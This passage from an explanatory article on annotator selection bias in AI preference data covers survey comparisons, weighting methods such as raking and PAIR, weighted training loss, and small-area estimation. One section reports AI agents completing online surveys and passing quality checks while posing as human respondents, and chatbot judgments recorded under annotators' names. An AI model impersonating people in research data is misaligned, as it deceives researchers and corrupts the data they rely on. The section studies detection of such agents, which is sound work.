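| Annotators hired from the willing | Usual margin of error around 65.2% | Number of random people with the same accuracy |
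|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.3 points | 48 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 81 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | 88 |

With 100 annotators, the margin of error still includes the true figure of 60%. With 1,000 it doesn't, and with a million the developer would be almost certain of a wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

A developer can't detect this problem from the data alone, because everyone in the data has R = 1. Calculating how R relates to the answers requires an outside source. Pollsters get one when officials count the votes after an election, but there is no comparable count of a nation's views on care homes.

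### Three surveys of vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign provided a rare chance to check surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures on how many American adults had received a first dose.

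| Survey | Typical size | Whom it could invite | Overestimate, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | The 81% of households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel that Ipsos recruited by post from a near-complete list of addresses | 4 points |

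The CDC's count was also imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the two large surveys were off by at least 14 and 11 points. In April 2021, a week of Delphi–Facebook data was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The 95% confidence intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The small Axios–Ipsos survey did better mainly because Ipsos recruited its panel more carefully. It invited people at randomly chosen addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those without internet at home. Adults with no education beyond high school make up 39% of the US population. Before weighting, they made up 35% of respondents in a March 2021 wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey, but 19% in the Delphi–Facebook survey and 14% in the Household Pulse survey. These adults were also less likely to have been vaccinated.

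Education can't be the whole explanation. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the variables they could take from Delphi–Facebook's weighting scheme. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook's own estimate for that period. When they dropped the 21 respondents from offline homes, the estimate rose by only half a point. They suspect that the large surveys also missed Republicans and rural people, but neither survey asked about party.

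A small sample does not by itself make a survey accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure.

### Who supplies preference data

Developers often find annotators through crowdwork platforms, which people choose to join. In the slides for their AAPOR course, Eckman and colleagues summarise research on these workers. They tend to be younger and better educated than the general public, with lower incomes. American crowdworkers also spend more time at home and more time alone. A recruiter can easily set a quota for age, but few would think to set one for time spent alone, which might well affect what an annotator thinks a lonely father needs.

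Pew Research Center tested the accuracy of opt-in panels in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023). In the summer of 2021, it asked about 5,000 US adults from each of six sources the same questions and compared the results with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the three opt-in samples and 2.6 for the three panels recruited by random selection. For adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, the opt-in error was about 11 points. Pew attributes much of this to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and mostly click "Yes". In the opt-in samples, 19% of respondents who said they were Hispanic answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the randomly recruited panels. Respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic count toward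 the quota, so a sample can meet its quota with too few Hispanic adults.

Enns and Marshall object that Pew tested only three opt-in samples, all filled by simple quotas, and that two of them drew on marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. They also point out that random recruitment has failed badly. All 81 of the probability-based polls that one of them studied from the last two months of the 2020 US campaign overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. That is a good reason not to trust a survey merely because it began with a random draw. Their objection about quotas is less reassuring for annotator samples, because platforms often use the same kind of simple quota to make a sample "representative".

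Prolific sells a "Representative Sample" of Americans with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same survey in late 2024 to one of these samples (1,510 people) and to 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other panels. The Ipsos sample also matched the census on education and income. In the Prolific sample, 6% had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 39% in the census, and fewer than 1% had not finished high school, compared with 10% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample was also more liberal and less religious than the Ipsos sample, and 64% had held a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

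The two samples also differed in their opinions. In the Prolific sample, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% in the comparison sample. Pauketat and colleagues found that age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the differences in attitudes. For instance, factors outside their model accounted for about 96% of the gap in moral concern for AI. This is consistent with non-ignorable selection, although other explanations are possible. The comparison sample also came from online panels, so it may be unrepresentative in its own ways.

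A developer may also face a trade-off between recruiting a representative sample and getting careful answers. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covers 13,053 people, reports that samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, but their responses were often less valid. Two attention checks early in a study improved the responses without making the samples less representative.

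### AI agents in online panels

Software may fill some of the places in a panel. An AI agent can open a survey, read the questions and click on answers, and it can do an annotation task in much the same way. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and ran an automated check for AI agents. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged respondents gave poor answers, more typical of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did. Platforms that run their own panels did best on nearly all measures, and marketplaces did worst.

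Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). But Prolific also funded the study and employs two of its authors. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could pass the usual quality checks, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool to them.

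Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much higher figures with their own tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed on the seven platforms they tried, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. In *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the pollster Gary Langer compared the estimates for Prolific, which were 6% from Zhang and colleagues and 4.4% from Westwood and a colleague.

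Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey alone, and agents that maintain a panel account without human involvement. They argue that Westwood's evidence doesn't establish the last of these. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

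Whether a chatbot helps an annotator or replaces them matters less for preference data than it does for a panel's security team. If an annotator pastes two candidate answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends, the record contains the chatbot's preference under a person's name and demographic details. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use of language models at close to a third in text-heavy crowdwork, and comparing long answers is that kind of work. So a low count of autonomous agents doesn't establish that the judgments are human.

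Even a few false respondents can distort a survey's results if they are concentrated in one group. Langer describes two YouGov surveys from 2024 that seemed to show a rise in churchgoing among young British adults. YouGov later apologised after finding fraudulent respondents concentrated in the groups the study emphasised, enough to move the main result by a few points.

### PRISM and the choice of raters

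*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to collect preference data from a much wider range of people and to record who they were. In late 2023, the researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, including some that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The 21 models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all long since superseded.

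For the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues bought samples of at least 300 people each, matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. These samples were still somewhat skewed compared with recent census data, and the researchers could only partly correct this. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate their regions' samples. The dataset as a whole still leaned towards White, Western and educated people. Of the 1,500 participants, 104 completed the survey but have no conversations in the data.

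Kirk and colleagues then tested whether the choice of raters matters. They drew a small group from one of the national samples, found the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone in the sample. They repeated this many times with random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 who were all men, all White or all aged 45 and over.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people rated worse. In the US sample, groups of men picked worse models for the population than mixed groups of the same size. All-White groups did slightly better than mixed ones for the US sample as a whole, but their choices left non-White participants worse off. Someone looking only at the average would therefore have preferred the less representative group. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants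 saw it alongside three others.

The test involved choosing among finished models, which is much simpler than training one. Participants' ratings also depended on things other than values; for instance, they marked models down for refusing to answer and gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers. And because Kirk and colleagues judged each choice by the ratings of other Prolific workers, no reanalysis of the experiment can show how the chosen model would suit people who would never join Prolific.

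### When a biased sample still picks the right winner

The care-home data put support for the needs-first answer at 65.2% instead of 60%, but most people prefer it either way. A developer could therefore argue that the difference matters little, because training mainly depends on which answer people prefer.

Whether the data show the correct majority depends on the true odds and the ratio of participation rates. The true odds of needs-first to duty-first people are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio of their participation rates is 10 to 8, or 1.25. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.875 in the data, which is a needs-first share of 65.2%. The larger group also takes part at a higher rate, so selection here can only exaggerate the majority. To reverse the result, duty-first people would have to take part at more than 1.5 times the rate of needs-first people. With a 90/10 split, the minority would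 have to take part at more than nine times the majority's rate.

Unequal participation is much more likely to reverse the result on close questions. With the same participation rates of 10% and 8%, a view that 47% of adults hold would get 52.6% in the data and appear to have majority support. The same would happen to any view with true support between 44.5% and 50% if its supporters participated at the higher rate. If the sampling frame excludes one side completely, the other side will always have a majority in the data, however few people hold its view.

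The ratio can also grow from one stage to the next. Suppose 5% of the needs-first annotators and 20% of the duty-first ones skip the care-home question because they dislike both candidate answers. The effective participation rates are now 9.5% and 6.4%, and the needs-first share in the data rises to 69%.

The Prolific comparison gives a rough idea of how large these ratios are. If true support for a ban on sentient AI was 66%, then opponents of the ban were about 1.5 times as likely as supporters to end up in the Prolific sample. Most of the sample still supported the ban, but a ratio that large would turn any majority below about 59% into a minority.

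Comparing many questions or groups is safe only if the ratio is the same for all of them, because then every figure is wrong but their order is right. Bradley and colleagues checked whether the large vaccine surveys ranked the US states correctly. In March 2021, the rank correlations were only 0.31 for Delphi–Facebook and 0.26 for Household Pulse, where 1 would mean identical rankings. By May they had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, even though the surveys' national errors had grown. Preference data probably have uneven ratios too, because a shortage of carers affects prompts about ageing parents far more than prompts about recipes.

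Training uses the size of the gap between the two answers' reward scores as well as their order. A participation ratio of 1.25 adds its logarithm, about 0.22, to that gap. On the care-home question, the gap grows from 0.41 to 0.63, which pushes the chatbot further towards the needs-first answer. This is acceptable to a developer who wants only a default answer to a lopsided question, but not to one who wants distributional pluralism.

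## Weighting annotators to match a population

Carers make up a quarter of the country's adults but only 5% of the care-home panel's annotators, so the data show 68% support for the needs-first answer instead of 60%. A developer could recruit more carers, but a survey researcher would more likely keep the existing annotators and weight them, so that each carer's answer counts several times. Pollsters do this routinely, but AI developers seldom do. In the slides for their AAPOR course, Eckman and colleagues list the main weighting methods and write that machine learning researchers "typically don't" handle unrepresentative samples.

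### Three ways to calculate weights

In post-stratification, a researcher divides people into groups, or cells, and gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

weight = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the sample

Each carer on the panel gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5, and everyone else gets 0.75 / 0.95, or about 0.79. Since 30% of carers and 70% of everyone else prefer the needs-first answer, the weighted share is

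0.05 × 5 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.79 × 0.70 = 0.60

which is the true figure.

To post-stratify on several characteristics, the researcher needs the population share of every combination of them, and published tables may give only the total for each characteristic. Raking, also known as rim weighting or iterative proportional fitting, needs only those totals. The researcher scales the weights to match one characteristic, then another, which slightly spoils the first match, and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. Suppose half of a country's adults are 50 or over and 65% have no degree. Of 1,000 annotators, only 300 are 50 or over and only 450 have no degree. Raking changes the weighted counts as follows:

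| | Annotators | Match age | Match education | Match age again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, no degree | 300 | 214 | 300 | 308 |
| Under 50, degree | 400 | 286 | 187 | 192 |
| 50 or over, no degree | 150 | 250 | 350 | 341 |
| 50 or over, degree | 150 | 250 | 163 | 159 |

By the last column, age matches the population exactly and education is off by only 0.1 points. But raking leaves the relationship between age and education as it was in the sample. Among these annotators, the odds of having a degree are a third higher for under-50s than for older people. They stay a third higher after raking, even if the real difference in the country is much larger.

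To calculate participation-propensity weights, the researcher estimates each person's chance of being in the sample and divides 1 by it. The estimate usually comes from a statistical model that compares the annotators with a good survey of the same population. If the panel includes 0.2% of the country's carers and 1.27% of everyone else, the weights are 500 and 79. Only the ratio between them matters, so weights of 5 and 0.79 would work equally well. The model can use many characteristics at once, including ones that don't divide neatly into cells, such as hours spent online. The researcher knows the chances of selection in a probability sample, but has to estimate them for an opt-in panel, using a model that may be wrong.

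All three methods assume that selection is ignorable given the variables used for weighting. Here, that means carers on the panel must answer like carers who would never join it. Suppose the panel attracts carers with lighter duties, and 40% of them prefer the needs-first answer, compared with 30% of all carers. The weighted share is then 62.5%. Weighting has removed most of the error, but the developer could not detect the remaining 2.5 points from the data.

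### The cost in precision

Weighting makes an estimate depend more heavily on some people than on others, which increases random error. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with a simple formula:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Kish's formula for effective sample size follows from the variance of an average. If everyone's answers have the same variance σ², an unweighted average of n people's answers has variance σ² / n, and a weighted average has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula, which is approximate because it treats the weights as unrelated to the answers.

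Weighting reduces the effective sample size only slightly when the weights are similar. Suppose nine people annotate an item, six with a weight of 0.75 and three with a weight of 1.5. The weights add up to 9 and their squares add up to 10.125, so the effective sample size is 9² / 10.125 = 8 annotations.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more when only 5% of 1,000 annotators belong to a group that makes up half the population. The 50 members of that group each get a weight of 10, and the other 950 each get about 0.53. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is about 190 (1,000² / 5,263). Because half of the estimate depends on 50 people, hiring a million more annotators from the other half of the population would raise the effective sample size only to about 200.

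Weighting the care-home panel is still well worth doing. It reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 annotators to 543, but without it the 8-point bias makes the panel about as accurate as 36 people chosen at random. If carers had the same opinions as everyone else, weighting would reduce precision by the same amount, with no bias to correct.

A recent survey about AI shows how large the loss can be in practice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The survey company Dynata recruited them from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education, and then raked the results on the same three characteristics. The quotas still produced too few people with little education, who made up 5.2% of the sample in India (roughly 107 people) and 3.8% in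 South Africa (roughly 77). In India the weights ranged from 0.28 to 17.36, so one respondent could count as much as 62 others.

When weights average 1, Kish's formula for effective sample size simplifies to the number of respondents divided by one plus the variance of the weights. With the standard deviations that Lundgren and Tallberg report, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 307 for the 2,060 Indian respondents and about 306 for the 2,026 South Africans. In Germany, where the weights hardly varied, the effective sample size was about 1,960 for 2,010 respondents.

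Lundgren and Tallberg also repeated their analysis without weights. Preferences pointed in the same direction, but the margins of error were narrower, and the Indian preferences for safety over innovation and for government authority over self-regulation became statistically significant. The narrower margins are a little misleading because they apply to a sample in which 58% of the Indian respondents were highly educated. The weighted figures also have a weakness, since people with little education who join an online panel may not think like those who don't. Weights also multiply careless answers, and 53% of Indian respondents failed a demanding attention check.

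### Copying annotations

Survey weights produce a better estimate of an average. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to test whether the weights also produce a better model. The method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates post-stratification weights for the annotators, multiplies them all by a constant, and rounds them to whole numbers. An annotation with a weight of 2 then appears twice in the training data. The developer doesn't need new annotations or special training software.

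The simulation used 3,000 tweets that had each been judged by 15 people for offensive language and hate speech. For each tweet, the researchers randomly selected 12 of the 15 judgments and calculated the share that were yes. They then invented a population with equal numbers of two types of people, A and B. Type A was less likely than the original annotators to say yes, and type B was more likely, by the same margin. They tried margins from 5 to 30 percentage points. With a margin of 20 points, a tweet that half the original annotators found offensive would offend 30% of type A and 70% of type B.

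They built four datasets from these simulated people:

| Dataset | Type A per tweet | Type B per tweet | Expected "yes" share for that tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, nine annotations | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Unbalanced, twelve annotations | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

The adjusted dataset starts from the unbalanced one, which has nine annotations per tweet. Type A makes up two-thirds of those annotators but half the population, which gives weights of 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives whole-number weights of 1 and 2, so each type B annotation appears twice. The result has 12 entries per tweet, but their effective sample size by Kish's formula is only 8.

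Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each dataset to classify tweets. They used 2,000 tweets for training and 500 for testing, and averaged the results of five runs with different random seeds. To measure calibration, they compared the model's predicted probability for each test tweet with the share of the original annotators who said yes. They also calculated the F1 score, which measures how well the model's yes-or-no classifications match the labels.

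For offensive language, calibration was worse with both unbalanced datasets, and the error grew as the two types differed more. The model trained on the adjusted data was calibrated about as well as the one trained on representative data. The F1 scores barely differed between datasets, so a developer who checked only the classifications would have missed the worse calibration. The similar scores make sense because an unbalanced pool might lower a tweet's "yes" share from 80% to 73%, which changes the probability but not the classification.

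The results for hate speech were unclear. Only 16.7% of the judgments were positive, and for a wide range of margins the model trained on representative data was the worst calibrated of the four. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. Arithmetic supports the second explanation. If one of a tweet's 12 original annotators saw hate speech, the "yes" share is 8%. With a margin of 20 points, type A's probability falls only to zero, while type B's rises to 28%. A balanced pool then averages 14%, and the two unbalanced ones average 9% and 7%, which are closer to the original 8%. When the researchers looked only at tweets that closely divided the original annotators, PAIR again improved calibration for offensive language and showed signs of helping with hate speech.

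The simulation can't show whether PAIR would work with real annotators, because it guarantees that selection is ignorable. The type B people in the data are random draws from the same distribution as the missing ones. The researchers also know everyone's type and the exact share of each type in the population. With real annotators, they would know age, gender and perhaps education level, but not how well these predict judgments. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used correlate with the annotations. They recommend choosing characteristics that social science research has linked to both participation and judgments.

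### Weights in the training loss

Instead of copying a record, a developer can give it a larger weight in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a reward model, the loss on one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. The weighted loss over the whole dataset is

(w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Weighting the training loss with weights from a probability sample estimates the average loss if everyone in the population had supplied data. *svylearn* (2026), a paper on software for machine learning with survey data, uses this weighted loss as the default. *Screening for Diabetes Mellitus in the U.S. Population Using Neural Network Models* (2024) similarly puts survey weights into the loss of a neural network.

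If the whole care-home panel compares the same two answers, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores equals the logarithm of the weighted odds. Weighting the carers reduces that gap from 0.75 to 0.41, the correct gap for a 60/40 split.

The weights matter here because the annotators disagree about the same pair, so no single gap can suit them all. Large networks often don't face such conflicts, because they can fit every example in their training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many photos a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. On a typical test photo, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed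 on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded in BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why this happens. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss on all of them by becoming more confident. In simple linear models, the boundary between the classes then moves towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Weights affect how quickly the boundary gets there, but not where it ends up. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains this intuitively. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and adding copies in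 the same place doesn't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for very wide neural networks, even when the weights change during training. A penalty on large parameters makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which weighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. The study attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned comparisons.

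However, Xu and colleagues showed that weights do determine the result for the part of the data that a linear model can't separate. Wang and colleagues restored the effect of the weights by changing the loss so that it falls more slowly for examples the model already classifies correctly. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples from one class changed the networks' behaviour even though weights didn't.

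Weights may or may not keep their influence on preference data, depending on whether the model can fit every label. PAIR contains contradictory labels for the same tweet, so a model can't fit them all and the weights keep their influence. In PRISM, participants held their own conversations, so their records rarely contradict each other directly. A large network could in principle fit them all, even if the participants disagree deeply. In a similar test, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their training photos the wrong label, and the networks still fitted every example and the weights still had little effect. Demographic weights are therefore most likely to work if several annotators judge each pair or if training stops early.

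Early stopping is realistic. Users normally train BERT for three or four passes, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 for their results with the most extreme weights to settle. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters for a single weighted pass, and the weights improved predictions at every size. An algorithm chose these weights to improve a smaller reward model's predictions on a target set of science, maths and coding preferences, so they had nothing to do with demographics. But the experiment shows that weights can influence a reward model of a realistic size.

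### Demographic weights on real preferences

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied demographic weights to PRISM to match the US adult population. They set quotas for seven characteristics, including religion and education, and used a lottery designed for citizens' assemblies to select 145-person panels that met them. People from underrepresented groups were more likely to be selected, and each person's chance of selection became their weight in DPO. They then used GPT-5.2 to compare how well the resulting models' answers followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write.

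The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The demographic weights may not account for all of this small gain, because the weighted version also gave each participant equal influence before applying those weights, while the unweighted version gave more influence to people who had supplied more comparisons.

A model trained only on one panel of 145 people did considerably better, beating the unweighted model 61.8% of the time. Better representation can't explain its lead over the weighted model, because the two training objectives are identical when averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. Sana and colleagues may have happened to draw a panel that produces a better model. The panel model also went through its much smaller dataset about 20 times, compared with twice for the others, although it kept its lead in a shorter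 run. Leaving people out may also affect a network more than giving them small weights, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

Using the panel to represent Americans also required a strong assumption that non-Americans could stand in for them. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US group, and many of the rest were British. Weighting could match the panel to the US population on seven characteristics, but a British pensioner's views on family duty might still differ from those of an American with the same characteristics.

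### When the full weights are too strong

Even if weights work as intended, matching the population exactly may not give the most accurate model. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, studied a linear model for two groups whose average outcomes differ. Full population weights remove the bias, but they make the model depend heavily on a few people from the smaller group. The share of the total weight that gives a group the best balance is

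(population share + η × sample share) / (1 + η)

Here η is larger when the outcomes are noisy or the model has many inputs, and smaller when there are more data or the groups differ more. In the earlier example, 5% of the 1,000 annotators come from a group that makes up half the population. If the groups differ by one standard deviation of the noise, that group should get about 42% of the total weight with 10 inputs and about 27% with 50, instead of 50%.

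The random-error part of this calculation contains the inverse of Kish's ratio, so the advice follows from the same loss of precision. But under this advice, the groups' influence is a means to accurate predictions. A developer who wants every member of the public to count equally may prefer the full weights and accept a less accurate model.

Weights are also useful in testing. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) used health data to train a model made of many small decision trees, with and without survey weights, and evaluated each version both ways. Weighting the evaluation made a larger and more consistent difference than weighting the training, so the paper recommends weighting the evaluation if only one change is possible. For a chatbot, that means weighting the people who rate its answers. Weighting the evaluation avoids the problem of networks that fit their training data, but it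 can only measure a mismatch with the population and doesn't correct it.

### What weights can't supply

Weighting cannot represent a group with no annotators in the data, because there are no answers to weight and calculating the group's post-stratification weight would mean dividing by zero. Researchers often merge the empty group with a similar one, for instance by combining women over 70 of one religion with women over 70 of another, and use the second group's opinions in place of the missing ones. Multilevel models do this more carefully by estimating a small group's views partly from those of similar groups, but they also rely on other people's answers.

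Copies and large weights don't add opinions either. If all three type B annotators of a tweet find it harmless, PAIR's copying only raises the count from three to six. Similarly, if the only person who objects to both care-home answers belongs to a group of 50 annotators with a weight of 10, the developer can make that objection count for more but can't learn how other members of the group would have explained it.

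A developer also needs accurate data on the weighting variables for both the annotators and the population. National statistics cover age and education, but not how comfortable people are discussing their families with a chatbot. Some annotators misreport their characteristics.

Weighting by demographics can't correct the earlier case, in which duty-first people are less willing to label data, even if the demographic figures are perfect. If every demographic cell has the same 60/40 split and the same gap in willingness, the needs-first share among annotators is 65.2% in each cell, so any weighted average of the cells is also 65.2%. The weighted dataset would match the census exactly but still have the full 5.2-point error, and its effective sample size would be smaller than before. To remove the error, the weights would have to account for whatever keeps duty-first people away. If that is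 a dislike of discussing family matters with a machine, the developer could ask annotators about it, but would also need a good survey that had asked the public the same question.

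## Estimating the views of small groups

A developer can weight a sample well enough to get an accurate national figure and still learn very little about the country's small groups, because the sample includes few of their members. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in who was sampled. For a group split evenly between two answers, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of respondents from that group. The standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 respondents and about 16 points with 10 respondents.

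Groups shrink quickly as a developer divides annotators by more characteristics. The table starts with 1,000 annotators and, for simplicity, uses equal group sizes at each step.

| Characteristics crossed | Groups | Annotators per group | Standard error at 50% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 500 | 2 points |
| Sex and six age bands | 12 | 83 | 5 points |
| The same and four levels of education | 48 | 21 | 11 points |
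| The same and ten regions | 480 | 2 | 35 points |
| The same and six religious groups | 2,880 | 0.35 | Mostly no data |

In the last row, about 71% of the groups have no annotators. Real groups differ in size, so even more of them would have none. Putting 100 annotators in every group would take 288,000 people.

### Combining a group's answers with a prediction

Government statisticians face the same problem when they need a figure for a county from a survey designed for a whole state. They use small-area estimation, which borrows information from other groups. The "areas" can be places or groups of people, such as women over 70 of one religion. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) describes the usual approach, called shrinkage, as pulling each group's own figure towards a prediction from a regression. The regression is a statistical model that relates the groups' figures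 to things already known about them.

The standard formula comes from the Fay–Herriot model of 1979, which its inventors used to estimate incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 people. For each group,

estimate = w × own figure + (1 − w) × prediction

w = A / (A + V)

V is the sampling variance of the group's own figure, and it is large when the group has few respondents. A is the variance of the groups' true figures around the regression's predictions, and it is large when the regression predicts badly.

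Suppose eight of the ten annotators from a small region (80%) prefer the needs-first answer to the care-home question. A regression based on the region's age profile and religion predicts 55%, and the true figures for regions typically differ from such predictions by 8 points. With 55% support, ten people give a standard error of 15.7 points. The weight on the region's own data is then

w = 8² / (8² + 15.7²) ≈ 0.2

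and the estimate is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 55 = 60%. With 100 annotators the weight would be 0.72 and the estimate 73%, and with 1,000 they would be 0.96 and 79%.

The standard error here is calculated from the predicted 55% because the region's own 80% is too unreliable. If all ten annotators had agreed, calculating the sampling variance V from their answers alone would produce zero, and the formula would give those answers all the weight. Datta and Ghosh note that statisticians normally smooth V before using it in the formula.

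The 8-point figure is estimated from the other regions. If the figures for many regions with ten annotators each scatter around their predictions by 17.6 points, and chance accounts for 15.7, the real differences between regions and their predictions are √(17.6² − 15.7²), or about 8 points.

The formula also gives a standard error for the combined estimate, √(A × V / (A + V)), which is about 7 points here. The prediction alone is as accurate as asking 39 randomly chosen people in the region, and adding the ten annotators makes it as accurate as asking 49. The 7-point figure is slightly too low because the developer has to estimate both the regression and the 8 points from data. With Datta and Ghosh's correction for this, the standard error rises to about 8.4 points for 50 regions of ten annotators each and three regression coefficients.

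### When a group really is unusual

Charles Stein and Willard James proved in 1961 that, for three or more unknown averages, shrinking the individual estimates gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true averages are. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. Shrinking their early batting averages towards the group's average cut the total squared error in predicting their averages for the rest of the season by 72%.

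The guarantee applies to the total error, however, so individual estimates can still get worse. Roberto Clemente's early batting average was .400, and shrinkage reduced the estimate to .294. He went on to bat .346, so the early average was too high and the shrunken estimate too low by about the same amount. In a simulation from the same chapter, shrinkage improved the estimates for nine of ten cases and nearly doubled the squared error for the tenth, which was far from the others.

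In the regional example, shrinkage improves the estimate for regions whose true support is within roughly 18 points of the prediction and worsens it for the rest. It would also make the estimate much worse for the religious minority in the earlier oversampling example, which supplies 20 of the 1,000 annotators and in which 11% of members prefer the needs-first answer. If the regression leaves out religion and predicts 60%, and A is the same as before, the weight on the group's own data is about 0.35 and the estimate is 43%. That is 32 points too high, whereas the raw figure would have had a standard error of only 7 points.

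A developer could limit the damage by refusing to move any estimate more than one standard error from the group's own figure. In the baseball example, this rule puts Clemente at .334 and loses only about 10% of the overall benefit. Including religion in the regression would serve the minority better, because the prediction would start much closer to 11%, but someone has to suspect that religion matters and have data on it. The choice of groups to borrow data from also matters. *Small Area Estimation under Spatial Regimes* (2026) uses neighbouring areas to improve agricultural estimates, but nearby areas may be a poor guide to a religious community's views on family duty.

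Shrunken estimates also make groups look more alike than they are, while raw figures exaggerate their differences. In the regional example, the true figures vary around their predictions by 8 points, the raw figures by 17.6 and the shrunken ones by 3.6. *Correcting the bias in the range of a statistic across small areas* discusses both distortions and a form of shrinkage that preserves the spread. A researcher who wants to know how much groups disagree shouldn't compare their raw figures or their ordinary shrunken ones.

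### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) starts with individual answers rather than the single figure per group used in the Fay–Herriot model, and it can produce an estimate for any combination of groups. In the care-home case, MRP would work as follows.

1. The developer divides the population into cells by characteristics such as sex, age, religion and education, as in ordinary post-stratification.
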